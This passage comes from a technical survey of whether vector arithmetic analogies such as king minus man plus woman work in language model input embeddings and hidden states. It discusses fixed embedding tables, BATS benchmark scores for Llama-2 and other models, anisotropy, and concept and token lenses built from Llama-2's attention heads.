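In an untied model such as Llama-2, the input embeddings could form exact parallelograms and still allow accurate prediction, but training doesn't require this because the later layers can supply the relations between words.

### What the input table has to do

The input table has to give each token a different vector, so that later layers can distinguish tokens and retrieve facts about them. A model can work fairly well even if these vectors carry no meaning. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, trained five models of about 1.8 billion parameters, one with an ordinary learned table and four with fixed ones. In the simplest fixed table, each vector is the token's number written in binary. Sixteen digits are enough for the 49,152 tokens, and repeating them 128 times fills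 a vector of 2,048 numbers. Training can't change these vectors, but it adjusts the layers and a separate output table.

Analogy arithmetic is meaningless in such a table. Suppose each token had a four-digit code, with *man* as token 5 (0101), *woman* as token 9 (1001) and *king* as token 6 (0110). Then *king* − *man* + *woman* would be 1010, or token 10, which could just as well be *carrot* as *queen*.

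Bochkov trained each model on 100 billion tokens. The best of the four fixed tables, which scaled all the codes to the same length, came close to the learned one:

| Test | Learned table | Best fixed table | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 72.7% | 71.5% | 50% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 57.8% | 53.3% | 25% |
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 47.7% | 44.5% | Near 0% |

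The learned table did better on all three tests, so it probably contains something useful, but the model keeps most of its ability without it. Bochkov trained each of these models only once. In a smaller experiment with three runs per design, the binary codes had a slightly lower perplexity than the learned table (2.36 against 2.44).

An earlier experiment used fixed vectors made from images of each token's characters. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, reports that a model with these vectors scored 22.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 11.4% for one with a learned table. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the gap is poor evidence of better reasoning. The training loss fell almost identically in the two models, which is a more useful result.

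Later layers can also supply the relation between a country and its capital. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied prompted models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. They found that a key step in naming a capital was often a simple addition to the hidden state by a feedforward network, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. When a model adds the relation at this stage, the input table doesn't have to contain it.

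### Countries and capitals

Learned input tables may still contain some of these relations. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, tested this in a 2023 blog post, *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*. He averaged the offsets between countries and capitals whose names were single tokens. This average explained 18.58% of the variance of pairs he had left out, compared with 0.25% for a random vector.

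The post doesn't name the model, but the vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it mentions would fit either GPT-2, which uses the same embedding table for input and prediction, or Pythia, which uses separate ones. If the model was GPT-2, the result may reflect the table's role in prediction as well as its role as input.

The post doesn't give a formula for the variance explained either. The usual measure is the share of an offset's squared length that lies along a given direction, which equals the squared cosine of the angle between them. If an offset is 10 long and extends 4.3 along the average direction, the share is 4.3² / 10², or about 18.5%. In a model with 768 numbers per vector, a random direction would explain 0.13% on average, which roughly matches Nanda's baseline.

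On this reading, the average offset is a poor guide to any particular capital. Moving from a country in the average direction, even by the best possible distance, would get only about 10% closer to its capital, since √(1 − 0.1858) is 0.90. If the offsets share nothing else, two of them would have a cosine of about 0.19, well below the roughly 0.5 needed for the right answer to rank above the starting word.

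Nanda suggests that real word2vec vectors should score closer to 100%, which would be true if the pairs formed exact parallelograms. But Fournier and colleagues measured an average cosine of only 0.198 between word2vec offsets for encyclopedic relations, which include capitals. By the same conversion, an average offset would explain roughly 20% of the variance, so 18.58% isn't obviously worse than word2vec would score. This doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally good, because capitals may be more regular than the other encyclopedic relations.

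Nanda also points out that his measure ignores the length of an offset. An offset twice as long gets the same score, so the measure can show that word pairs share a direction but not that they form a parallelogram. He suspects that models rely mainly on directions and that exact lengths matter little for a property that a word either has or lacks.

A more serious limitation is that the average offset doesn't depend on which capital belongs to which country:

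(*Paris* − *France*) + (*Rome* − *Italy*) = (*Rome* − *France*) + (*Paris* − *Italy*).

On average, mismatched pairs would extend just as far in this direction as correct ones. The comparison with a random vector therefore has the same weakness as Park and colleagues' baseline, because much of the 18.58% may come from a general difference between capitals and countries.

### Directions that a model may not use

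The input table also encodes simpler properties. Nanda found that a linear regression could recover the number of characters in a token from its vector, after he removed unusual tokens such as one made of 512 spaces. Here length along the direction does matter, because each extra character adds a step of the same size. Another clear direction separates tokens that begin with a space from those that don't. *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* used linear probes on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, to recover whether a token contains a particular letter.

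A model doesn't necessarily use every direction that researchers can find in its vectors. A commenter on Nanda's post tested this on the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, which can predict where lines break in fixed-width text. Removing the token-length direction from the input embeddings had little or no effect on these predictions, even though token length should be useful for making them. Strengthening the direction made no significant difference either.

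Nanda replied that in the model he was studying, changing this direction mattered a lot for ending lines after 80 characters. He and the commenter wondered whether Pythia encodes length in several directions, so that removing one leaves the others intact. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) later found that a model tracked its position in a line by adding up the lengths of individual tokens. MW and JB report that changing the letter information in GPT-J's embeddings affected its behaviour. Some models therefore use spelling information from the embedding table, but each direction has to be tested separately, and Nanda's post doesn't report a test of the direction from countries to capitals.

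### Words that the tokenizer splits

Most analogies can't be tested on input embeddings, because at least one of their words has no vector of its own. Sheridan Feucht, who led one of the experiments on Llama-2's hidden states, gives this as the reason for not using input embeddings. The slides for *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (2026) show the tokenizer splitting "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", and "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". "New York City" becomes three tokens. Even a tokenizer with an entry for every English word would have this problem with names and phrases.

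Adding the pieces' vectors doesn't solve the problem of split words. The piece "pat" has the same input embedding in "patrolling" as in "a pat on the back", and "rolling" has the same one as in "rolling hills", though neither has much to do with guarding an area. The model's layers have to combine the pieces, so Feucht and colleagues read a word's hidden state at its last token.

An analogy has four words, so even a modest share of split words rules out many analogies. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) dropped 59 of 360 survey words because they weren't single tokens. If 84% of words are single tokens, as in that survey, and splits are independent across the four words of an analogy, only about half of all analogies can be tested. The testable share should be lower for Llama-2, whose vocabulary is much smaller than those of most newer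 models.

The remaining words are also unrepresentative. Tokenizers usually keep frequent words whole and split rare ones, so a test limited to single-token words mostly covers common words, which may be easier.

Some words have several vectors, because a vocabulary can include separate tokens for *king* and *King*, each with and without a leading space. If the analogy test excludes only the exact tokens in the question, the other versions of *king* remain possible answers, and their vectors are likely to be very close to the original's.

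### GPT-2 and BERT in 2020

In 2020, Fournier and colleagues ran the most complete published test of input embeddings, though it is now mainly of historical interest. They ran BATS on the vectors that GPT-2 and BERT look up before any layer runs. Both models use tied embeddings, so the same vectors also serve as unembeddings.

| Relations | Model | Accuracy, question words barred | Accuracy, question words allowed | Average cosine between offsets | Pairing consistency |
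|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | GPT-2 | 11.9% | 1.9% | 0.097 | 0.651 |
| Inflections | BERT | 56.8% | 1.8% | 0.217 | 0.821 |
| Derivations | GPT-2 | 35.9% | 24.8% | 0.270 | 0.732 |
| Derivations | BERT | 28.8% | 22.9% | 0.178 | 0.632 |
| Encyclopedic | GPT-2 | 1.4% | 5.0% | 0.071 | 0.513 |
| Encyclopedic | BERT | 4.1% | 7.3% | 0.151 | 0.569 |
| Lexicographic | GPT-2 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.011 | 0.508 |
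| Lexicographic | BERT | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.016 | 0.517 |

On inflections, BERT came fairly close to word2vec's 68.6%, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't explain GPT-2's low score. BERT learns from the words on both sides of a gap, while GPT-2 learns only from the preceding words. But the two models also differ in their tokenizers and training text, so the table isn't enough to identify the cause.

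BERT, like GPT-2, did better than word2vec on derivations. The gap was largest when the question words were allowed as answers, a setting in which word2vec got 0.5% right. Leaving out split words may explain some of the difference. Rare derived words are seldom single tokens, so a test limited to single tokens would keep mostly common pairs and have fewer wrong answers to choose from.

GPT-2's offsets for encyclopedic pairs were barely more parallel than shuffled ones, although those for capitals may have been more parallel than the category's average. BERT's pairing consistency was slightly above word2vec's 0.559, but its accuracy on the standard analogy test was about a fifth of word2vec's 19.8%. The test can therefore make BERT look much worse than word2vec at relations that both encode about equally weakly.

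### Current models

No one appears to have published an analogy score on a standard test set for the input embeddings of a current open-weight model. Guha's list of neighbours covers only *king* − *man* + *woman*. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared the input embeddings of more than 40 language models with human categories, but did not test analogies. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) measured how parallel the offsets were in four recent open-weight models, but used hidden states from every fourth layer.

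The evidence for shared directions is better. Kozlowski and colleagues studied 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, in the embedding tables of Google's Gemma 3 models. For each scale they took ten pairs of opposites, normalized each offset to length 1 and averaged the offsets. They measured the cosine between this average direction and the vectors of 301 other words, and compared the cosines with people's ratings of those words. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Whitening the vectors, as Park and colleagues do, reduced the correlations by about 20% on average.

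They also tested whether the models use these directions. In one example, moving the input vector for *winter* towards *beautiful* made the model more likely to answer *kind* when asked whether the word is more associated with *kind* or *cruel*. Across the 28 scales, such side effects were larger when the directions of the two scales were more closely aligned.

Gemma 3 uses the same table for input and output, so training for prediction may have produced some of this structure. The correlations were somewhat weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, several of which have separate input and output tables. This fits Lopardo and colleagues' finding that a shared table resembles an output table more than an input one, although the models differ in many other ways.

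Word pairs can share a direction for gender even when their offsets differ greatly. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) broke down the input embeddings of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B using independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the values are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve. They labelled each direction by inspecting its highest-scoring tokens. *King* and *queen* both scored highly on a direction labelled "Royal", and *queen* also scored highly on one for women. But each word also scored highly on a direction for its first letter, K or Q.

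Spelling components like these would prevent an exact parallelogram even if the gender component were identical in both pairs, because going from *king* to *queen* replaces K with Q, while going from *man* to *woman* replaces M with W. Similarly, going from *France* to *Paris* replaces F with P, while going from *Italy* to *Rome* replaces I with R. Liu and Han did not measure how much of each offset comes from spelling, so it isn't clear how much these differences lower analogy scores.

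## Llama-2's final hidden states on a standard analogy test

The input table has no vector for a word that the tokenizer splits, but researchers can average the hidden states that the layers produce for its pieces. Freestone and Karmaker Santu (2024), in *Word Embeddings Revisited*, used this averaging to run the BATS analogy test on the last layer of Llama-2-7B. Mahajan and colleagues, including both researchers, extended the comparison from six models to thirteen.

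Both studies run each word through the model by itself, then apply 3CosAdd to the averaged final hidden states. The candidate answers are about 80,000 words from WordNet and BATS, excluding the words in the question.

Mahajan and colleagues also report one of the baselines that Linzen used, which ignores the offset and returns the nearest neighbour of *king*. (The example in their appendix has it return a neighbour of *woman* instead, but the scores are far too high for that. If the question is *student* : *students* as *wife* : what, the nearest neighbour of *students* will hardly ever be *wives*.) The baseline figures below are averages of the four BATS categories:

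| Model | Kind | 3CosAdd | Nearest neighbour, no offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada-002 (OpenAI) | Commercial embedding model | 41.2% | 13.5% |
| PaLM 2 Gecko (Google) | Commercial embedding model | 39.8% | 12.3% |
| GloVe | Static word vectors | 34.8% | 16.1% |
| word2vec | Static word vectors | 32.3% | 18.1% |
| SBERT | Sentence encoder | 24.3% | 14.1% |
| LASER | Sentence encoder | 22.7% | 7.6% |
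| USE | Sentence encoder | 17.4% | 10.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Open-weight language model | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| OLMo 7B | Open-weight language model | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Open-weight language model | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Open-weight language model | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| SimCSE | Sentence encoder | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| OpenELM 3B | Open-weight language model | 1.7% | 3.5% |

Embedding models and sentence encoders turn a whole text into one vector, so a program can compare texts by comparing their vectors. The 3CosAdd scores are the same in the February 2025 preprint and the December 2025 conference version.

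Llama-2 has the highest analogy score of the five open-weight language models and is the only one in which the offset helps. In the other four, 3CosAdd does worse than returning the nearest neighbour, so on balance the offset moves the point away from the right answer. Analogy scores don't follow general ability. Llama 3 gets 66.6% on the MMLU exam, compared with 46.2% for Llama-2, but its analogy score is only a third of Llama-2's.

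The comparison with static vectors is slightly unfair to Llama-2. Word2vec and GloVe lack vectors for many of the 80,000 words, so the researchers searched only about 50,000 words for word2vec and 60,000 for GloVe, which left fewer possible wrong answers. But this probably accounts for little of the gap. The GloVe vectors that Gladkova and colleagues tested had a vocabulary of about 302,000 words and still scored 28.5%, nearly twice Llama-2's score. SBERT and LASER also beat Llama-2, even though the researchers searched the full list for both.

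### What the 2025 abstract claims

Mahajan and colleagues write in their abstract that large language models "perform better on analogy tasks" than classical models when words stand alone. They count any decoder with more than a billion parameters as a large language model, and they include ada-002 and PaLM's embedding model. The claim holds for those two but not for the open-weight language models. The group as a whole averages 16.0%, below the six classical models' average of 22.3%.

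The claim seems to be left over from the earlier study, in which Freestone and Karmaker Santu compared ada-002, PaLM's embedding model and Llama-2 with three sentence encoders. The large models had the higher average in that study (31.8% against 21.5%). Adding four weak language models and two strong sets of static vectors reversed the result. In the body of the 2025 paper, Mahajan and colleagues report that SBERT, GloVe and word2vec often rank above the open-weight models.

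### Word forms and meanings

The average for Llama-2 combines two quite different results:

| Relations | Llama-2, 3CosAdd | Llama-2, no offset | word2vec, 3CosAdd | word2vec, no offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 23.0% | 13.0% | 77.5% | 39.4% |
| Derivations | 27.1% | 11.8% | 31.9% | 19.6% |
| Encyclopedic | 5.5% | 5.4% | 13.7% | 6.8% |
| Lexicographic | 2.3% | 2.6% | 6.2% | 6.6% |

The offset roughly doubles Llama-2's accuracy on word forms but doesn't improve it on relations of meaning. The baseline uses one question per word pair, or about 500 per category, so differences of 0.1 and 0.3 points are well within the noise.

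Word2vec's offset doesn't help with synonyms and opposites either, but it doubles the encyclopedic score. The largest difference between the two models is in inflections, which account for about three-quarters of the gap in their overall scores. (The word list probably makes inflections easier for every model. WordNet mostly contains dictionary forms, so most of the plurals and verb endings on the list must come from BATS itself, and few wrong ones compete with the right answer.)

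Llama-2 nearly matches word2vec on derivations, which may be partly because each word's vector is an average over its tokens. Suppose the tokenizer splits *remarry* and *recreate* after *re*. Later tokens can't affect the hidden state of *re*, so it is identical in both words. Since this shared vector is half of each word's average, it makes the offsets from *marry* and *create* more alike, regardless of what the model has learned about the prefix. But averaging is probably not the whole reason, because GPT-2's input embeddings also did better on derivations than on inflections in the test by Fournier and colleagues.

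The category scores can also hide large differences between relations. The encyclopedic category has ten relations, including capitals, male–female pairs and animal sounds. A score of 5.5% could mean 55% on one relation and 0% on the other nine. Neither paper gives scores for individual relations, so they don't show how Llama-2 does on pairs like *king* and *queen*.

Mahajan and colleagues tried other scoring rules on the same vectors. Averaging the offsets of many pairs raised Llama-2's overall score to 20.0%, mostly through gains on word forms, so a single pair's offset is a noisy estimate, as it was in word2vec. Searching by the direction of the offset alone gave 5.3% for Llama-2 and at most 0.3% for the other open-weight language models, compared with 12.0% for word2vec. This rule works poorly with any vocabulary, but the near-zero scores provide no evidence of a shared direction in the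 newer models' final states.

LRCos, the classifier-based method, more than tripled Llama-2's encyclopedic score, to 17.6%. The final hidden states therefore contain some information about meaning that the offset doesn't recover, though part of the gain may come from repeated answers. If *Spanish* is the right answer for several countries, the classifier can learn to favour *Spanish* without linking any country to its language.

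### Crowded vectors

Mahajan and colleagues suggest in their preprint that language models may "over-generalize" because they learn from so much varied text, and so give unrelated words similar vectors. This crowding, called anisotropy, is well documented. The vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even random pairs of words have high cosine similarity. Freestone and Karmaker Santu found higher cosine similarities between random words in Llama-2 and ada-002 than in the other four models they tested. In Llama-2, cosine similarity barely distinguished pairs with related meanings from random pairs.

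The simplest form of crowding is a large vector *c* that every word shares. It can't break an exact parallelogram, because

(*king* + c) − (*man* + c) + (*woman* + c) = *queen* + c.

It can change the result of a near miss. In the earlier toy model, *king* − *man* + *woman* is (4, 2), *queen* is at (4, 5) and *monarch* is at (4, 0). If we give every word a third number, always 20, the two candidates change places:

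| Word | Cosine to computed point | Cosine after adding the shared number |
|---|---|---|
| *queen* | 0.91 | 0.990 |
| *monarch* | 0.89 | 0.995 |

The cosine between *man* and *queen* rises from −0.42 to 0.93, although the two words have little in common. As the vector shared by all the words grows, ranking by cosine turns into ranking by ordinary distance, which puts *monarch* closer to the computed point. Mean-centring, which subtracts the average word vector from every word, removes this kind of shared vector.

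Mahajan and colleagues tried mean-centring the vectors when measuring similarities. This brought the average cosine similarity close to zero for ada-002 and PaLM's embedding model, but only reduced it for Llama and Mistral. The remaining similarity can't come from a single shared vector. It may come from a large clump of words with nearly identical vectors and a few words far away from it. That arrangement would be a more serious obstacle to finding the right neighbour.

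The paper links the near-zero averages of the two embedding models to their good analogy scores. But centring raised the average cosine in word2vec and GloVe, which also did well. The paper gives no analogy scores for centred vectors, which would have tested this link directly.

Other evidence counts against crowding as the main cause. ada-002 has the best score in the table, even though it was among the most crowded models before centring. Crowding is usually worse in the middle of a model than at the end. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.85 between random hidden states at mid-depth in all five model families it covers. In four of the families, the cosines fall sharply in the last two layers. If Llama-2 follows the same pattern, its middle layers are more crowded than its last one,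 yet Feucht and colleagues got 47% on capitals from middle layers, though with a much shorter list of candidates.

### Words without a sentence

Llama-2 rarely processes a single word with nothing before it, and the vector it produces for one is unusual. Mahajan and colleagues measured the angle between a word's final hidden state in isolation and its final hidden state in a sentence. The average was between 70 and 88 degrees for Llama-2, depending on the kind of sentence, and between 45 and 56 degrees for SBERT. When the same word appeared in two paraphrases of a sentence, its Llama-2 vectors were only 41 degrees apart. The analogy test uses isolated words, so its vectors are quite unlike the ones Llama-2 computes for the same words in ordinary text.

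Testing words in sentences helped with BERT. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT's vectors for words run alone with vectors averaged over 10 or 100 sentences containing the word. The averaged vectors did better on all the tasks, including BATS, and ten sentences worked nearly as well as a hundred. With the best settings, which also averaged over several layers, BERT beat static fastText vectors on BATS, though Vulić and colleagues caution that the two models were trained on different texts.

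The same change might raise Llama-2's score, but neither Llama-2 study tested it. A lack of context doesn't explain how the language models rank. Of the five open-weight models, Llama-2 has the largest angle between its vectors for a word alone and the same word in a sentence, but also the best analogy score.

### Vectors for predicting the next word

Llama-2 uses the final hidden state at *Athens* to predict the next word, which could account for the split between word forms and meanings. Whether a word is *happy* or *happiness*, or *follow* or *following*, strongly affects which words can come next. Athens being the capital of Greece matters much less, so there is little need for the last layer to keep that fact in a regular form.

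BERT provides a partial comparison, because its last layer predicts a hidden word at the same position instead of the next word. Vulić and colleagues measured its accuracy on BATS layer by layer, averaging each word's vectors over up to 100 sentences. Accuracy rose from 22.0% before the first layer to 29.3% at layers 2 and 4, fell to 17.1% at layer 9, and recovered to 22.9% at layer 12, the last. It may have recovered because BERT's last layers again represent the word at that position. Llama-2's last layers predict the next word, so they would not return to representing the current one. The two studies of Llama-2 tested only its last layer, so they can't show whether its accuracy falls in the later layers.

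Even if prediction shapes the final states, it doesn't erase the meaning of the current word. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small networks that used a model's final hidden states to predict how people judge words in sentences. The networks did about as well with Llama-2's states as with BERT's at predicting how concrete a noun is and how strongly a word relates to senses such as vision and hearing. A trained network can combine the numbers in a vector in any way that works, whereas the analogy test needs the information to take the form of equal offsets.

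### Training for similarity

The two models at the top of the table are products for comparing texts, while Llama-2 is a text generator that researchers have used for the same purpose. In their preprint, Mahajan and colleagues propose that differences in training also contribute to the gaps between models. They point to contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of other texts farther apart.

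Training for similarity is not enough to produce good analogy scores. SimCSE, which was trained contrastively, scored 2.5%, below four of the five language models and below its own baseline without an offset. SimCSE learned from whole sentences, so a single word may be an odd input for it, but SBERT also learned from whole sentences and scored 24.3%.

The lead of the embedding models is also narrower than their overall scores suggest:

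| Relations | ada-002 | PaLM 2 Gecko | word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 76.1% | 74.3% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| Derivations | 67.7% | 60.9% | 31.9% | 35.1% |
| Encyclopedic | 11.5% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 26.2% |
| Lexicographic | 9.7% | 12.2% | 6.2% | 6.0% |

Nearly all of it comes from derivations. On encyclopedic relations, both embedding models do slightly worse than word2vec and much worse than GloVe.

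Comparing a language model before and after similarity (contrastive) training would be a better test than comparing products that differ in many other ways. Feng and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B, using versions that other researchers had first changed so that each position could also draw on later words. This change alone made the vectors more crowded and often less informative. Contrastive training then reversed much of this effect. The resulting models beat BERT at judging whether a verb describes an action with an end point and whether it describes one that lasts, but they did not consistently beat the original Llama-2 at predicting concreteness. Feng and colleagues did not run an analogy test on any of these models.

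## Filtering Llama-2's hidden states, and sentence analogies in newer models

Llama-2's hidden states do much better on analogies about capitals when researchers take them from the middle of the model and filter out information that has little to do with meaning. Feucht and colleagues measured 47% accuracy without a filter and 80% with one. Even the unfiltered score is far above Llama-2's 14.5% on the BATS test, but no single cause explains that gap, because the two tests differ in the layer, the text before each word, the treatment of split words, the relations and the number of candidates. Comparing filtered with unfiltered states is cleaner because both use the same words, phrases and candidates.

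### Reading a word at its last token

To get a vector for *Athens*, Feucht and colleagues run "She travelled to Athens" through Llama-2-7B. The tokenizer splits the name into "Ath" and "ens", and they keep the hidden state at "ens" after a chosen layer. They do the same for *Greece*, *China* and *Beijing*, each in a separate run with the same phrase. Then they compute *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* and check whether *Beijing* is the nearest word.

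They use the last token because at "Ath" the model has not yet processed the rest of the word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that the parts of the model that copy whole words also tend to attend to this position. To copy *windowpane*, which Llama-2 splits into "window", "p" and "ane", they attend mostly to "ane". The correlation between how strongly a component copies words and how much it attends to their last tokens is only moderate (0.44).

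The phrase before each word depends on the relation. Currencies follow "You will have to pay in", family words follow "Did you talk to her", and most grammatical pairs follow "Here is a random word in English:". If the phrase only adds the same vector to every word, it preserves any parallelogram the words form. Accuracy on well-known capitals was slightly higher without the phrase, so the phrase doesn't explain why the arithmetic works for capitals.

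The test is much easier than BATS because the only candidates are the words in the task. The currency task covers 30 countries, so it has at most 60 candidates.

The test is harder than usual in another respect. Feucht and colleagues evidently did not apply input exclusion, since the wrong answers are often words from the question. Word2vec's accuracy falls sharply without that rule, and the short candidate list doesn't help here because it includes the question words. The questions about capitals also go from country to capital, which was the harder direction for word2vec in Linzen's test. A raw score of 47% is therefore better than it looks, though Feucht and colleagues did not run word2vec on the same candidates.

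### How irrelevant information interferes

A hidden state for *boat* has to hold other information besides the fact that boats float and carry people. This may include that the word is English, lowercase and singular, that it starts with *b*, and that it rhymes with *coat*. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this other information interferes with the arithmetic. They also point to evidence that Llama 3.2 represents how words sound, although it was trained only on text.

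In a talk, Feucht illustrated the idea with a plane for meaning and a separate axis for a word's first letter. In the invented example below, the first number separates Chinese places from Greek ones, the second separates capitals from countries, and the third is the first letter's position in the alphabet. *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* gives the point (1, 2, −3).

| Word | Vector | Cosine to computed point | Cosine with the third number cut to a tenth |
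|---|---|---|---|
| *Beijing* | (1, 2, 2) | −0.09 | 0.98 |
| *Athens* | (−1, 2, 1) | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| *China* | (1, −2, 3) | −0.86 | −0.61 |
| *Greece* | (−1, −2, 7) | −0.95 | −0.99 |

The first two numbers form an exact parallelogram, but the nearest word is *Athens*, one of the question words. *Greece* comes later in the alphabet than the other three words, so subtracting it moves the point far along an axis unrelated to capitals. When the third number is small, *Beijing* is clearly the nearest word.

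How much interference the test can tolerate depends on its size relative to the offset. Suppose every country differs from its capital by the same vector *o*, but each word also has an irrelevant part of length *e*, and all these parts are at right angles to *o* and to one another. Each measured offset is then *o* plus the irrelevant part of one word minus that of another, and the cosine between two measured offsets is

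|o|² / (|o|² + 2e²).

If *e* is as long as *o*, the cosine is 1/3, and the starting word ranks above the right answer under Fournier and colleagues' condition for vectors of equal length. Halving *e* raises the cosine to 2/3, and the right answer then ranks higher. A filter can therefore turn failures into successes without removing all the interference.

### Heads that copy meanings and heads that copy spellings

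The filter comes from the model's attention heads. A head is a small unit within a layer that selects earlier positions and adds information from them to the current hidden state. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total.

Some heads, which earlier research called induction heads, help the model repeat text it has already seen. If a passage contains the word *cardinals*, split into the tokens "card" and "inals", and the same lead-in occurs again, a head can attend to the earlier occurrence and make "card" more likely. In the dual-route paper, Feucht and colleagues distinguished token induction heads, which copy the next token exactly, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

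To find the concept heads, they made two prompts. One contained a sequence of random tokens, a word such as *cardinals*, and then the same random tokens again. The other ended the same way, but its first half contained different random tokens and no *cardinals*. They took one head's output just before the word would recur in the first prompt, inserted it at the same place in the second, and measured whether "inals" became more likely after "card". A head that carried only the next token should make "card" more likely but not "inals". They averaged the effect over 1,024 names and other terms. To find the token heads, they used random tokens in place of words and measured the probability of the very next token.

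The individual effects were tiny. Llama-2's strongest concept head raised the probability by only 0.0011 on average, and that was about ten times the effect of the second strongest. The ranking might therefore seem too noisy to use, but switching off many heads at once gave clear results:

- Without the top concept heads, Llama-2 got worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense.
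- Without the top token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning.

With 32 token heads switched off, Llama-2 paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing the order of the phrases. The same change made Llama 3 8B replace a loop in a program with a one-line equivalent. The separation between the two groups of heads was weaker for single-token words, so their functions partly overlap.

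Feucht and colleagues later used 80 heads for the filter, a number that comes from the same paper. They took the outputs of the top concept heads while Llama-2 was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then often gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. This worked best with about 80 heads, succeeding almost 40% of the time, which is close to the model's normal accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese. They chose 80 based on translation, so the analogy scores don't benefit from tuning that number on the analogies.

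### Building a lens from the heads

When a head attends to a single position, a "value" matrix V compresses the hidden state there from 4,096 numbers to 128. An "output" matrix O then expands the result back to 4,096 numbers, which the head adds to the hidden state at the current position. The product OV therefore determines what the head can pass on from a word, regardless of why the head attends to it.

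Feucht and colleagues add up these products for the 80 highest-ranked concept heads:

L = Σ O V.

They call this matrix a concept lens. The token lens is the same sum over the top 80 token heads. Multiplying a word's hidden state by either matrix gives roughly what the heads would output if they all attended only to that word. The result is approximate because the heads are in different layers and normally receive different versions of the hidden state. They note that adding heads across layers had worked in earlier research, perhaps because the middle layers represent information in similar ways.

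The analogy test then computes L*Athens* − L*Greece* + L*China* and finds the nearest transformed word. Because the lens is linear, applying it after the arithmetic, as L(*Athens* − *Greece* + *China*), gives the same vector.

Feucht and colleagues found that the lens, a matrix that sums the products of 80 heads, has full rank, so it stretches some directions and shrinks others but deletes none. One head's product has a rank of at most 128, meaning its output varies in at most 128 independent directions, but 80 heads together have more than enough to cover all 4,096. They had first thought of the lens as a projection that keeps a "semantic subspace" and deletes everything else, which is not literally true.

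They then kept only the strongest directions of each lens and set the rest to zero. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 directions, a sixteenth of the total, but it didn't improve. The full lens presumably already shrinks the other directions enough to make them harmless, much as cutting the third number to a tenth was enough in the toy example.

Full rank also limits what the lens can show about the parallelogram. An invertible matrix can't turn four vectors that don't form an exact parallelogram into four that do. It can only change which departures from the parallelogram count as large. Taking cosines after the lens is the same as leaving the hidden states alone and measuring them with the inner product

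⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀLᵀLv.

Park and colleagues based their inner product for unembeddings on the spread of the whole vocabulary. Here it depends on what a particular group of heads reads, so meaning and spelling have different geometries. The jump from 47% to 80% is consistent with nearest-neighbour scores depending heavily on the measure of closeness.

### Capitals, family words and verb endings

The concept lens worked best for capitals, while the token lens worked better for verb endings. On pairs such as *code* and *coding*, accuracy rose from about 30% to about 80%.

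As a control, Feucht and colleagues built a lens from all the attention heads in the model. If any set of attention weights removed the interference, this version should work as well as the others. The results for some of the relations from the Google set were:

| Relation | Example | Lens that works | Better than using all heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | *Athens*, *Greece* | Concept | Yes |
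| Family words | *uncle*, *aunt* | Concept | Yes |
| Present participles | *look*, *looking* | Token | Yes |
| Plural nouns | *cow*, *cows* | Either | Yes |
| Verbs ending in -s | *search*, *searches* | Token | Yes |
| Adverbs | *amazing*, *amazingly* | Token | No |

Comparatives and superlatives, like adverbs, gained nothing from choosing particular heads, but for most relations the choice mattered in the expected way. Either lens can find plural nouns, which involve both a change of meaning and an added letter, but only the token lens finds the -s on the verb *searches*, which mostly marks agreement with the subject.

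The family-word questions, such as *son* − *daughter* + *mom* = *dad*, are the closest test to *king* and *queen*. On these questions, the concept lens did better than the raw hidden states, the token lens and the lens made from all heads. This is the best evidence that Llama-2's hidden states contain a fairly regular male–female offset that other information partly obscures. But the list of family words is short, and finding *dad* among a few dozen relatives doesn't show that *queen* would come first among tens of thousands of words.

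The candidate list also makes the capitals test easier, because it contains only countries and capitals. Any offset that leads from countries to capitals in general rules out about half of the candidates, and *Beijing* then only has to be closer to *China* than the other capitals are. Testing a mismatched pair, such as *Rome* − *Greece* + *China*, would show how much the score depends on subtracting the right country, but Feucht and colleagues don't report such a test. In word2vec, scores on encyclopedic relations depended very little on using a matched pair.

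The scores also come from the best layer for each task, chosen on the same questions used for scoring. This probably inflates the scores of every method somewhat, including the raw hidden states, so it casts more doubt on the 80% figure than on the finding that the lens helps. They tested the arithmetic only in Llama-2-7B, although the dual-route paper had found both kinds of head in three other models.

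The feedforward networks in later layers can turn a country into its capital by adding a vector. Feucht and colleagues speculate that this vector may be the same as the offset *Athens* − *Greece* computed through the concept lens, but they haven't compared the two.

### Relations that no lens can fix

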